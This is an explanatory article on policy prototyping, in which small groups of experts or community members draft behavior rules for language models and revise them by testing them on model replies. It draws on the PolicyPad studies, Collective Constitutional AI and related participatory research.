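# Interactive policy prototyping: drafting rules for AI behavior by testing them on model outputs

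## What policy prototyping is and where it came from

Policy prototyping is a workshop method for writing rules for how a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, should respond to people. A small group who know a subject well, such as therapists, lawyers or members of an affected community, draft some rules and give them to a model. They read the model's replies to realistic messages and revise the rules in the same sitting. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* after watching a company draft rules with outside experts who had no way to try them out. The term "policy prototyping" comes from design and from government, where civil servants had experimented with prototypes of public policies a decade earlier.

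### The basic terms

A *behavior policy* is a written set of rules and guidelines for how a language model should respond. The term is unrelated to government policy and to the "policy" of reinforcement learning, which is the function a trained agent uses to pick its next action. One rule might require the model to ask which jurisdiction a user lives in before fully answering a legal question. A group of legal experts wrote a rule like this in a later study, *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025).

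A *case* is a concrete user message or conversation that people use to try out a rule. Some studies call it a scenario. In one sample case from the 2024 paper, a business owner has traded equity for startup advice and thinks the advice was poor. The owner wants to form a new corporation without the adviser, and asks whether this would work or whether they could win the resulting lawsuit. The owner doesn't mention a state or country.

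A *system prompt* is a set of instructions for the model that comes before the user's message. For example, it might be "You answer legal questions from the public. Follow these rules", followed by the draft rules. You can change it by editing the text, without retraining the model.

A *policy-informed model* is a model that is given the current draft of the policy, usually in its system prompt. It should ask where the company is registered before discussing the merits of the business owner's plan, whereas an ordinary chatbot might start with the merits. The people who wrote the rule can see whether the model asks.

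### Why a model's rules can face a test in minutes

The case for this kind of workshop rests largely on speed. A group can edit a sentence, regenerate the reply to a case and read the result within a few minutes. Lawmakers cannot test their rules this quickly. In Britain, officials normally review a regulation within five years of its coming into force and every five years after that (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025). For Acts of Parliament, the Hansard Society's *Did you get the memo* describes a standard process in which the government produces a memorandum three to five years after Royal Assent, when a bill becomes law. By then, the law's effects are hard to separate from those of other events. Feng and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on this contrast. They found prototyping public policy attractive in concept but difficult in practice because feedback takes so long, and they thought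 language models were unusually well suited to it because a system prompt changes behavior at once.

The comparison somewhat overstates what a workshop can show. A review of a law examines what happened to people, while a workshop test shows only what the model writes. Finding out whether a user in distress calls a crisis line after reading the reply would take field evidence and time, much as evaluating a law does.

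The quick test also depends on the model doing what its prompt tells it to do. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) presents a training method that teaches models to reason about whatever principles they are given when they are used. Across five models, the trained versions won between 82.5% and 94.7% of pairwise comparisons against system prompting, on principles not used in training. Evidently, models with prompting alone follow rules much less well than they could. So when a reply in a session looks wrong, the cause may be a bad rule or a model that followed a good rule badly.

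### Prototyping in design and in government

Designers have long built rough versions of things to learn from them. Kimbell and Bailey (2017), in *Prototyping and the New Spirit of Policymaking*, traced the practice through computing, product design and interaction design, and compared it with the architect's scale model and the painter's sketch. One definition they collected, from computing in 1987, describes a working model that is crude, incomplete and quick to build. The design researcher Pieter Jan Stappers described prototypes as "things we make to find out things". Designers also distinguish low-fidelity prototypes, which only loosely resemble the final product and are easy to change, from high-fidelity ones, which look and work much like it.

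Governments took up the idea in the 2010s. The British Cabinet Office launched Policy Lab on 1 April 2014. The Design Council's *UK Cabinet Office launches new policy design lab* (2014) named MindLab in Denmark and Helsinki Design Lab in Finland among the unit's models. Kimbell, in a separate study of the unit, put its core team in the first year at the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff. In its first blog post, Policy Lab (2014) described a project with the Home Office and the Sussex and Surrey police on how victims experience reporting a crime. It also announced plans to try "rapid prototyping and iterative development in policy" alongside ethnographic research and data science.

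Policy Lab's *Open Policy 2015* (2015) describes a prototyping session for civil servants, who began by making ducks and monkeys out of Play-Doh. Andrea Siodmok, the head of Policy Lab, used the exercise to make the point that a prototype makes an idea tangible, so that many people can discuss and improve it together. Three groups then had 45 minutes and a table of craft materials to redesign a visit to the family doctor around the motto "the patient will see you now", and each group acted out its result in two minutes. The post also reports that policymakers were already describing their policies as "alpha" and "beta" versions, the software industry's terms for unfinished releases.

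A mock-up of a doctor's surgery made from craft materials can show where a plan is confused, but not how patients would behave in a real surgery. Kimbell and Bailey warned that a rapid prototype may overpromise, or mislead people about whether an idea would work in a complex environment. A behavior policy has an advantage here because the draft itself already steers the AI model, so the prototype differs from the final policy mainly in polish.

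The rest of their criticism applies almost unchanged to language models. They could not see how small local exercises would connect with formal democratic decisions, and they worried that prototyping can hide the politics of who gets to take part and strengthen the people already in charge. The same objection applies when a company picks the experts, sets the agenda and decides what to do with the draft.

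### Adjusting rules and verdicts until they fit

The method is rough and fast because it comes from design. Philosophy better explains why looking at particular cases should improve a general rule. *Botender* (2025), which presents a system for communities to design their own chatbots, connects this idea to reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls named in 1971.

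The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as working back and forth among our judgments about particular cases, the rules we believe govern them, and the theoretical reasons for accepting either, revising any of these until they cohere. Nelson Goodman proposed the same procedure for logic in 1955. On his account, a rule of inference is justified by agreeing with the inferences we judge to be good, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to drop.

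In the encyclopedia's example from ethics, many people start out believing that rationing medical care by age is as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but people do not change race, so a system that treats the young and the old differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Some of them still object to unequal treatment but come to think that rationing by age could be acceptable under some conditions.

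When the model follows the draft rule and the reply looks wrong, a workshop group can rewrite the rule or decide on reflection that the reply was right. *Botender* adds that the most useful cases to discuss are often those where people's verdict conflicts with the current principle, or where people disagree with each other.

Policy prototyping only partly matches Rawls's method. Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgments. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people making such judgments should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the result. A therapist who writes rules for a chatbot is well informed but may have a stake in the result, because the chatbot may compete with the therapist for clients.

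Philosophers also distinguish narrow equilibrium, in which people fit principles to the judgments they began with, from wide equilibrium, in which they test both the principles and the judgments against rival principles, arguments and background theories. A workshop of an hour or so will reach narrow equilibrium at best. Two groups can write coherent drafts that contradict each other, and a developer can't use coherence to choose between them.

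*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies reflective equilibrium to model training. It compares the raw text a model learns from to initial judgments, human ratings of the model's replies to considered judgments, and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave to a stress test of the equilibrium. In this analogy, the training process makes the adjustments, whereas in a workshop they are made by people who can give their reasons.

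### Consultation without a test: Collective Constitutional AI

The best-known earlier attempt to let the public write a model's principles was a one-way process. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes this project of the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The participants were 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements.

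Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers wanted statements that both groups liked. They scored each statement *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated probability of agreement in each group *g*:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over all groups *g*

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just short of the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement that no one in one group supports scores zero, however popular it is in the other. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a model on these instructions using Constitutional AI, a technique in which AI-generated feedback, guided by written principles, replaces much of the human feedback.

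The project did well by its own measures. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test than a model trained the same way on Anthropic's principles, and the two performed about equally in language understanding and mathematics. But the contributors finished their work before the model was trained, and some of its behavior might have surprised them. They had endorsed principles about impartiality, and the trained model declined more often to give opinions on political questions. The researchers think this is why its answers represented Americans' opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, in every part of the political spectrum. The contributors might have accepted this, but the process gave them no chance to review the model's behavior and change the wording of the principles.

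Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they could have shown participants examples of model behavior to connect abstract principles to what they produce, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. Their finding of low polarization should be read with this in mind, because it is easier to agree that an AI should be respectful than to agree on what a respectful reply to a particular message would be.

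Feng and colleagues mainly contrasted their 2024 proposal with this project. They borrowed the phrase "participatory ceiling" to describe the position of contributors who cannot check what became of their input or revise it. They offered prototyping as an addition to such exercises, not a replacement. That seems right, since a vote among a thousand sampled adults has some claim to represent a public, unlike a workshop of nine people.

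### Nineteen workshops at OpenAI

The observations behind the proposal come from a 15-week project from January to April 2024. OpenAI and a small group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine clinical mental health experts to write rules for how a model should answer users' mental health queries. Workshops lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and not every expert attended every one. Eight of the experts had doctorates in clinical psychology and one had a master's degree, and all were based in the United States. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid them. The 2024 paper concealed the company and the subject, and used altered sample cases to keep the subject hidden. Feng and colleagues disclosed both in the later paper.

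In the earlier weeks, the experts mostly sorted example queries into a taxonomy, debating which labels to use and which to merge. Later they mostly wrote rules, using a shared spreadsheet to suggest changes to proposals, combine similar entries and vote. They had no model that followed what they wrote until the last few workshops.

For example, an expert whom the papers call E3 said that playing down a client's feelings can help in therapy, but that a model would have trouble telling when, so the group barred the model from doing it. The experts then had no way to check whether the rule stopped the behavior or had side effects, such as making the model treat every passing worry as grave. E9 worried that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize" and wanted to know how the rules would "actually play out". E7 wanted to see a conversation from the user's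 side. The experts could have opened a public chatbot in another window, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. They suggest that the experts were busy with the exercises or didn't know about custom system prompts. These observations led to the first of the 2024 paper's four guiding principles, which is to encourage direct experimentation with short loops between drafting and testing.

The experts spent much of their time on wording. E3, who had begun to group the rules under themes, said that phrasing the themes was taking up most of the time. E9 regretted the effort put into wordsmithing. E5 thought the group should note what was right or wrong about a reply and leave the perfect phrasing for later. These comments led to another guiding principle, which is to work at low fidelity by getting the substance down roughly and letting automated tools refine the text afterwards.

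This principle is the most open to doubt, because the workshops don't show that effort spent on the wording of rules is wasted. The complaints were about taxonomy labels, theme headings and sample replies, none of which a model has to follow. A rule's wording, however, is what the model has to go on, and the later paper acknowledges that a model can misinterpret vague or poorly written policies.

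The discussion became substantive when participants had concrete cases to consider, so the paper recommends using scenarios as guiding artifacts. For a message from a user who had dark thoughts, E1 wanted the model to ask how severe they were, how long the person had felt this way and what support they had. E2 suggested asking users who could not reach a professional quickly to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. E3 wanted the model to ask what the user could afford to pay for therapy, so that it could point some people to community services. Participants also arrived at rules by noticing repetition across cases. E7 described seeing the same mistake over and over and concluding "that needs to be a rule".

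The remaining principle is to support live collaboration. All the experts said working together was enjoyable and productive, and E9 recalled colleagues raising things that had never occurred to her. The group also settled some disagreements quickly, such as one over what a user had meant by a query. But quick agreement can mean either that discussion cleared up a misunderstanding or that somebody gave way.

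In the final three workshops, the researchers brought early versions of a drafting tool. The first version was a shared document beside a chatbot that used the document as its policy, so the experts could now write a rule and see how the chatbot's reply changed. They soon asked for more features, including ways to link each edit to its effect and compare replies across cases. When the second version seemed to separate writing from testing, E9 objected that seeing a rule change the response had been "one of the key parts".

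This shows demand for a working model among nine people from one profession in one country, who noticed the lack of one while drafting rules. The researchers were designing a tool to meet that need. They also led some of the sessions, and one of them coded the transcripts. The study had no comparison group that wrote rules with a working model from the start, so it doesn't show whether testing leads to better rules.

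### The four-step cycle

The later paper, which also introduces a shared editor for such sessions called PolicyPad, turns these lessons into a procedure:

1. The group reads a small set of cases that reflect how people really use AI in the domain.
2. With those cases in mind, the group settles on its heuristics, which are short quality standards for the draft itself. One that the researchers supplied as a starter asks that a statement make its scope clear if it applies in some situations and not in others.
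3. Guided by the heuristics, the group drafts policy statements together.
4. Members test the policy-informed model on the cases. What they see may lead them to add cases, heuristics or statements, and the cycle repeats until the session ends.

The jurisdiction rule illustrates one turn of the cycle. Suppose the group has tried it on the business owner's message, and the model asked where the company is registered. Someone then opens another sample case from the 2024 paper, in which a tenant eight months behind on rent faces eviction in two weeks and mentions that the condo is in Los Angeles County, California. A model that applies the rule literally might still ask for the jurisdiction, wasting the tenant's limited time. The group adds "unless the user has already given it" to the rule, then reruns the business owner's message to check that the model still asks there. Software engineers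 call this kind of re-check a regression test.

### What kind of document a draft could feed

Feng and colleagues aim for low-fidelity drafts. They leave it to future work to turn these into finished documents with polished wording, illustrative examples and perhaps legal sign-off. In 2026, such finished documents have names such as "model spec" at OpenAI and "constitution" at Anthropic. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) says they contain high-level objectives, prohibitions, rules and strategies for resolving conflicts, and character traits such as curiosity, honesty and care.

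Anthropic's 2026 constitution also discusses when a model should follow rules and when it should use judgment. Clear rules make behavior more predictable and easier to evaluate, but they don't cover every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model applies them rigidly. Judgment adapts better to new situations and competing considerations. A statement like the jurisdiction rule clearly fits in the parts of such a document that set rules. Where a developer relies more on the model's judgment, the experts' reasons for a rule and the cases that made them change it may be more useful than the rule itself.

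## Choosing participants, cases and starting text

Before anyone writes a rule, the organizer of a drafting session chooses the participants, the cases and usually some text for participants to react to. These choices matter because a group can only fix the problems it notices. Clinicians may overlook that advice to confide in a friend assumes a community where people talk about mental health, and users may not realize that a court can obtain their chat logs.

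### Who counts as an expert

For the PolicyPad study, Feng and colleagues defined an expert as someone who had at least two years of client-facing work and had completed or was working toward an advanced degree, such as a master's or PhD. They wanted both practical experience and formal training to inform the rules. They call the definition narrow and acknowledge that people dispute what expertise means, particularly in democratic decisions.

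The researchers recruited 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts through personal connections, university mailing lists, professional Slack channels and referrals. The experts worked in eight groups of two to four. The researchers aimed for about three per group because their earlier workshops suggested that a group of that size can collaborate while leaving each person room to contribute. Each participant received $150 for a 90-minute session. All the mental health experts and ten of the legal experts were based in the United States, so the drafts draw heavily on American law and clinical practice.

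The participants described as experts varied widely in experience. The mental health experts averaged 10.5 years of practice and the legal experts 5.6, and nine of the twelve legal experts were still working toward a law degree. Five of the ten mental health experts had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops. An organizer who wants to know how newcomers respond to the method should recruit practitioners without that background.

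Experience with AI may matter too. Of the 22 participants, 18 used generative AI regularly. In workshops with 20 legal experts, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, 2024) found that those who used AI more were also more open to detailed, customized answers from a model. This is a correlation in a small group, and the causation could run either way, since people who trust AI may use it more. Still, an organizer who recruits mostly regular users should probably expect a more permissive draft.

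### What experts and users each contribute

Experts know about risks that users can't easily see. The lawyers in the 2023 workshops pointed out that conversations with a chatbot aren't legally privileged, as conversations with an attorney are, so a prosecutor could obtain a user's admissions. They also worried about models advising people on incomplete facts. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), an audit of 23 models dating from 2023 onward, supports that worry. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the transcripts found models failing to ask for relevant facts, and people who acted on the resulting advice could lose their homes or be deported.

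But experts don't necessarily want what users want. Most of the lawyers preferred a model that gives legal information without recommending what to do. Lay people seem less cautious. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that they favored a language model's legal advice even though they could tell it from a lawyer's. That doesn't make the advice good, and lawyers may worry about being replaced. Cheong and colleagues list the absence of clients as a limitation of their study, and it is a serious one, because clients know what help they can get when they can't afford a lawyer.

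Legitimacy is also an argument for including the people a rule affects, even where experts would write a better rule. According to the University of Washington page on the legal-advice project, groups with irreconcilable preferences may still accept a decision if the process represented them. The project therefore divided the work between experts, who named the considerations that matter, and members of the public, who judged which replies were appropriate.

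### Two studies with affected communities

Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, worked with 13 people aged 18 to 24 who identified as Asian, Black or Hispanic/Latino. They recruited through earlier youth research programs, community organizations and word of mouth, and 29 people expressed interest. Participants had to be using a chatbot at least once a week, but not necessarily for mental health, so the group included one person who had never used one for that purpose and three who hardly ever did.

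On the first day, participants held two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT on topics they chose. Two posed as a Hispanic student in conflict with a white friend who supported anti-immigration policies. ChatGPT told them it was okay to stay quiet, which one of them found cold and generic. An international student from Asia described burnout tied to her parents' sacrifices, and felt that ChatGPT's self-care advice treated a family and cultural matter as an individual problem. On the second day, teams wrote wishlists, drew storyboards and made mock-ups. One team designed a questionnaire covering topics such as ethnicity, immigration history and household dynamics, so that the chatbot would ask about a user's background instead of guessing.

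Few of the young adults discussed the loss of privacy from disclosing this much, and only one had named privacy breaches as a concern in the survey beforehand. By contrast, three of the eight PolicyPad groups, whose members were clinicians and lawyers, wrote that a model should tell users early on that confidentiality is limited or absent. The young adults did notice cultural assumptions that a clinician might have overlooked.

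The researchers took several precautions that would suit any session on a sensitive subject. Participants used university accounts in a temporary chat mode, which kept their conversations out of model training. They could work alone or in pairs. The researchers also didn't share their own list of problematic AI behaviors until the second day, so that it wouldn't shape participants' first reactions.

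The other study, *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026), describes three workshops in March and April 2025 at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where eight graduate students wrote rules for using AI in a design course. The main difficulty was authority, because anyone who had broken the existing rules had good reason to keep quiet in front of a professor. Two fellow students with no role in grading therefore led the discussions without faculty present. A visual arts professor did give a guest session on making zines, the small booklets in which the students published their rules. The faculty researcher saw only de-identified transcripts. The students were candid, and one said that ChatGPT had sometimes done 80 to 90% of an assignment.

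Ten of the 21 students in the course completed the screening form, and the researchers chose eight who differed in grades, AI use and degree program. They also interviewed two students who had declined to join because of their views on AI or their schedules. Other organizers would also benefit from interviewing people who decline, since people who object to a technology are likely to stay away from a workshop about how to use it.

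| Study | Participants | Time and pay | Did a model apply their rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (PolicyPad) | 22 mental health and legal experts | 90 minutes, $150 | Yes |
| Cheong and colleagues | 20 legal experts | About 1 hour, $100 | No; they judged sample replies |
| Jeon and colleagues | 13 young adults of color | About 8 hours over two days, $180 | No; they used ordinary ChatGPT |
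| Seki and colleagues | 8 graduate students | 11 hours, $220 | No; they tried the rules on their own work |

Of these four groups, only the PolicyPad professionals saw a model follow what they had written. The young adults could not find out whether their questionnaire would lead to better advice or to more stereotyping. The students wrote rules for people, so they tested the rules by following them in a design exercise. One rule capped AI's share of an assignment at 50%, and a student who tried it found it too rigid because it counted using AI to speed up layout work the same as using AI to do the thinking.

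The community studies took much longer than the expert sessions and paid participants much less, roughly $20 an hour compared with $100. An organizer who recruits both community members and experts for one project will have to justify or close the pay gap. None of the four studies put professionals and the people they serve in the same group. The students talked freely without faculty present, so it seems safer to start with separate sessions and compare the drafts afterward.

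### Building a set of cases

Outside researchers rarely have logs of real conversations, which would be the natural source of cases. Feng and colleagues wrote ten conversations for each field, borrowing topics and language from existing question sets. For mental health they used MENTAT, a dataset of realistic clinical questions that clinicians had annotated. For law they used the cases from the 2023 workshops, many of which came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help.

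The lead researcher turned this material into conversations of one to five turns. The researcher made up the user's follow-up messages and generated the chatbot's replies with the same Llama 3.3 model that would later apply the drafts. The paper acknowledges that real users might respond differently. They might ignore the chatbot's question or answer a different one, and a rule that works on a cooperative, invented user could then fail.

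Each group had two drafting tasks, one on the model's conversational tone and one on guardrails, meaning firm limits for safety and legal compliance. For each group, the researchers randomly selected five of the ten cases for the first task and used the other five for the second. They chose five cases per task to fit the session into 90 minutes, and they leave the best number to future work. Each task had 25 minutes of drafting, which allowed only five minutes per case.

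### How lawyers' factors became new cases

For the 2023 legal-advice workshops, Cheong and colleagues collected a larger set of 33 cases from r/legaladvice and from the experience of a practicing attorney on the team. They looked for variety in what the user wanted (such as to get out of trouble or to help somebody else), in who else might be affected, and in whether the harm was physical, financial or mental. The paper reports seven workshops, but the project's web page reports six.

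Participants saw 20 randomly chosen cases. Each person picked two to four of them and spent 10 to 15 minutes deciding how a model should respond. They could write their own reply or choose from seven strategies, which ranged from a content warning through refusal and neutral information to recommending actions. They also noted the factors behind their choice, then discussed them with the group for about half an hour. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose recommending actions.

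The researchers drew 25 factors from the discussions and grouped them under the user, the query, the AI's capabilities, and the effects on users and others. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what their legal strategy should include. The lawyers wanted to know which states the company operates in, whether minors play the games, what kind of data it collects, and whether its advertisers collect data too.

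A list like this helps in preparing a session because each factor suggests another case. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, gave GPT-4 a case and one factor and asked it for variations. For the advertisers, it produced versions in which they collect no data, collect it independently, or share it with the company. A group that writes a rule for the first version can check whether it still works for the third.

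Drafters can use the factors to choose what to vary, but Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the factors don't determine how the right answer should change. Their sample replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to refuse detailed legal advice. Newer chatbots refuse less, according to the 2026 audit, so a group drafting now would do better to read replies from a current model and spend its time on how to answer well.

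The wider argument for starting from cases is that people may agree about a particular case even when they can't agree on a principle or what it means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) traces this idea to the common law and to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on reasoning by analogy. Its author has since started working with the legal-advice team, so the paper isn't an independent endorsement.

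### How the choice of cases steers the rules

Feng and colleagues say that a different set of cases could have led to different rules, and their legal groups may be an example. Questions on a public forum often leave out important facts, and one lawyer in the 2023 workshops complained that "so many facts are missing". Two of the four PolicyPad legal groups, working with cases in the same style, wrote rules requiring the model to get key facts before helping. The 2026 audit suggests that this is a real problem, but the choice of cases may well have determined how much of a 25-minute task the groups spent on it. The same lawyers might have written about something else if the questions had been long and well documented.

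Random selection from a broad pool keeps an organizer from choosing cases that favor a particular rule, but a small sample can easily miss rare events. If 5% of the conversations in a pool involve a crisis, the chance that five random cases include none is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An organizer would need 59 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, which is far too many for a short session. Someone therefore has to deliberately add any rare situation that is dangerous enough to need a rule.

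Cases can be chosen by theme. Feng and colleagues suggest, for instance, a session built on transcripts of conversations in which chatbots fed users' delusions. The group would get to know one kind of failure well, but it might also write rules that are too heavy-handed for other users. Including a few ordinary conversations, such as one with a user excited about an unusual but harmless idea, would help reveal this.

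Participants can also write cases, preferably before the session so that this doesn't use up drafting time. Their cases can include situations that an organizer would not think of, as the young adults' conversations about immigration and family duty did. But people can only write about what they know to look for. Jeon and colleagues asked participants to explore when a chatbot might push back on a request, and several didn't know what to ask to make it push back. Participant-written cases are therefore likely to cover everyday experience better than a model's limits.

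For a first session with five cases, it seems sensible to use a mix, perhaps two random cases, two chosen for a known danger and one from the participants. No study has tested this mix. An organizer with more time should use more cases.

### Starter rules and heuristics

Organizers also have to decide how much to write in advance. Starting from a blank page takes time, and people who have never written rules may not know where to begin. For this reason, Seki and colleagues offered their students 24 possible topics and invited them to add others. Only one student added a topic, which became a rule that instructors should give examples of acceptable AI use.

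The other nine final rules grew out of the supplied list. One requires faculty to disclose their own AI use, which the paper presents as a concern missing from top-down policies. The student leaders had put it on the list from their own experience. The participants may have shared the concern, but the workshop can't show that they would have raised it unprompted, and the paper acknowledges that the list may have caused confirmation bias. The research team also condensed 40 student drafts into ten rules and checked them against published research. One student had proposed allowing AI only in the later stages of design. The team thought AI could help with early ideas, and the proposal is not among the final ten.

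The PolicyPad groups started with less. Their document opened with three objectives based on OpenAI's Model Spec: help users achieve their goals, consider benefits and harms to a broad range of people, and respect social norms and the law. In the sessions that used the full tool, they also had three heuristics: make each rule's scope clear, write clearly and precisely, and include insights from real-world professional practice.

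None of the groups changed the supplied heuristics at first, though some later added their own. One mental health group added that jargon should be defined, after realizing that the facilitator didn't know some of its terms. A legal group whose draft was getting long added that no two statements should conflict.

The heuristic about professional practice had the most visible effect. It led three of the four mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that helps clients find their own reasons to change. One group told the model to paraphrase what the user says, as a therapist would, but to avoid the technique when someone is at immediate risk of harm.

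Two of the four legal groups objected to the same heuristic. A participant in one said that lawyers' rules of professional responsibility don't apply to non-lawyers and suggested removing it. A participant in the other said that if those rules did apply, the model could not even begin to suggest answers. Yet these were the two groups that told the model to ask for facts such as the user's jurisdiction or the date of an offense, as lawyers ordinarily do. They seem to have rejected the duties that come with a license but kept the working habits. A clearer heuristic might be to identify which of a profession's habits a model should adopt and which of its duties cannot apply to a model.

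The dispute also led the researchers not to analyze participants' ratings of how well another group's draft met the heuristics. A high score meant little when some experts disagreed with the heuristics themselves.

### A checklist for preparing a session

- Write down who will use the model and who else its answers could harm, then check which of these people have a seat.
- Decide what counts as expertise for this subject, and record participants' years of practice, country and AI use.
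- Keep groups to about three people. Separate anyone who grades, treats or employs another participant.
- Choose a facilitator with no power over the group, and tell participants who will see the recordings.
- Ask a few people who decline the invitation why they did, and interview them if they are willing.
- Set pay for the whole commitment, including any cases that participants write beforehand.
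- Note the source of every case and whether the user's follow-up messages are real.
- Put rare but dangerous situations into the set by hand, alongside ordinary conversations that a strict rule might spoil.
- Set some cases aside before drafting begins, so that nobody writes rules to fit them.
- Run all the cases through the model without any draft rules and save the replies for comparison.
- Mark which starter rules and heuristics the organizer wrote, and invite the group to delete them.
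- Rehearse with two or three outsiders, and cut cases if they run out of time.

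## Running the cycle of drafting, testing and revising

Once the participants, cases and starting text are ready, the group aims to draft and test several times in one sitting. If it writes for an hour and tests only once at the end, it will have no time to fix the problems it finds. PolicyPad, the shared editor from the study of mental health and legal experts, is a good guide to what a session needs because its designers added most of its features after watching experts struggle without them.

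### The 90-minute timetable

Feng and colleagues had each group write one part of its policy in the full version of PolicyPad and the other part in a simpler editor with a chatbot beside it. The order varied between groups. A group that started with the full version followed this timetable:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator explains the session and participants introduce themselves |
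| 5–20 | Demonstration of PolicyPad, with time to try its features |
| 20–45 | Drafting and testing the first part of the policy |
| 45–50 | Demonstration of the simpler editor |
| 50–75 | Drafting and testing the second part |
| 75–90 | Exit interview |

The researchers needed two tools for their comparison, which found that groups wrote more rules not found in published policies when they had the full version. Using two tools meant that participants spent 20 minutes learning software and only 50 drafting. An organizer who isn't comparing tools can use one throughout and send out a demonstration video beforehand, which would leave more than an hour for drafting.

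The drafting periods had little structure. The facilitator followed up on specific points when the conversation died down and otherwise let the participants lead. If a group reads five cases at a minute each, it has 20 minutes left, enough for about five four-minute cycles. With so few cycles, a facilitator should probably step in when the group has gone five minutes without looking at a reply from the model.

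In the exit interview, participants compared the tools and talked about their hopes and worries for AI in their field. Outside a research study, the group could use this time to reread the draft and write down the reasons for its less obvious rules.

### How the draft reaches the model

The draft is in the middle of the screen, in a document that everyone can edit at once. When a participant asks for a reply, PolicyPad sends the draft to the model as its system prompt, with added instructions to follow the draft, so participants don't need to know how to write prompts.

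The study used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Feng and colleagues chose it because its replies were comparable to those of popular chatbots, yet it had no detailed policy trained into it beyond basic guardrails. This makes the effect of a draft easier to see. The same rule might change a commercial chatbot's replies less, or differently, because training has shaped its behavior more strongly. Llama 3.3 is also far behind the models people use in late 2026, so some of the experts' rules may correct mistakes that newer models rarely make. A group drafting today should test on the model that will eventually follow its rules, if it can get access.

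PolicyPad divides each case into the earlier messages, the user's newest message and the model's newest reply. Only the newest reply changes when the draft changes, which limits what a long case can test. For example, regenerating the fifth reply won't test a rule that tells the model to disclose early on that the conversation isn't confidential, because the researchers prepared the first four replies in advance. To test that rule, the group needs a case with a single message.

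People can put text that the model shouldn't follow yet in a *drafting block*, which the group can see but PolicyPad leaves out of the prompt. The group can then debate a proposal without changing the replies that other members are testing.

### Testing alone and sharing what turns up

Each participant has a private sidebar of cases, where they can regenerate the newest reply under the current draft, continue the conversation by writing the user's next message, write a new case, or add an extended conversation to the shared collection. The designers kept the sidebar private so that people could pursue their own concerns and try to break the draft without the group influencing them. That privacy seems worth keeping, since participants in the study tended to agree with each other and rarely pushed back.

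One good reply is weak evidence that a rule works. A model's output is normally partly random, so the same draft and case can produce a good reply and then a bad one. If a model follows a rule in 80% of its replies, the chance that three replies all look right is 0.8³, or about 51%, so someone who checks three replies will miss the problem about half the time. With ten replies, that chance falls to about 11%. People without technical training are likely to stop too early. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), a paper on chatbots that teachers set up, cites earlier research in which non-experts overgeneralized from single successful trials and struggled to anticipate messages unlike their own.

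Participants can type "@" and a case's title to put a small label for that case in the shared document. When they find a reply that the group should see, they can flag it, which makes the label glow orange. Anyone can click the label to open the conversation in their own sidebar. A participant can also *spotlight* the case, which expands the label into a card where everyone sees the full conversation and can edit the model's reply together. Flags came late in the design, after experts who tried an early version asked for a way to bring private discoveries to the group.

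### Saving a version and re-running every case

After a meaningful change, someone saves a new version of the draft. PolicyPad then regenerates the newest reply in every case and adds the draft to a version history, under a title that summarizes the change. A second model checks the draft against the group's heuristics and highlights any that the draft seems to break. The designers meant this check to start a discussion, and the group can overrule it.

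Saving a version in PolicyPad runs a regression test on every case at once. (*Botender* also generates new cases to try.) PolicyPad doesn't point out which replies have become worse, so somebody has to read them all, though a group of three with five cases can divide them up. An earlier prototype included automatic notes on how each reply had changed, but the experts thought these might be clutter.

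Participants also wanted to choose when to save. E4 preferred a save button in order to "dictate when I get to do the comparison". It helps to save after each substantive change, since a group that edits four rules before saving can't easily tell which edit altered a reply.

PolicyPad is open source, but a group can approximate it with a shared document and any chatbot that accepts a custom system prompt. After each round, one member pastes the new draft into the system prompt, runs the cases and copies the replies back into the document. This is slower, and the group will probably test less often.

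### Writing a rule or editing a reply

The direct way to write a new rule is to find a fault in a reply and forbid it. One lawyer in the study noticed that a reply included a judgment about whether a risk was worth taking. A fault like this is easy to name, so the group can write a rule against it and regenerate the reply immediately.

Often, though, people can tell that a reply is wrong and could write a better one, but can't say what general rule it breaks. In PolicyPad, the group can then spotlight the case, rewrite the reply and save it. A reasoning model uses the changes, along with the current draft and heuristics, to propose a rule meant to bring future replies closer to the edited one. If the group accepts the rule, PolicyPad adds it to the draft.

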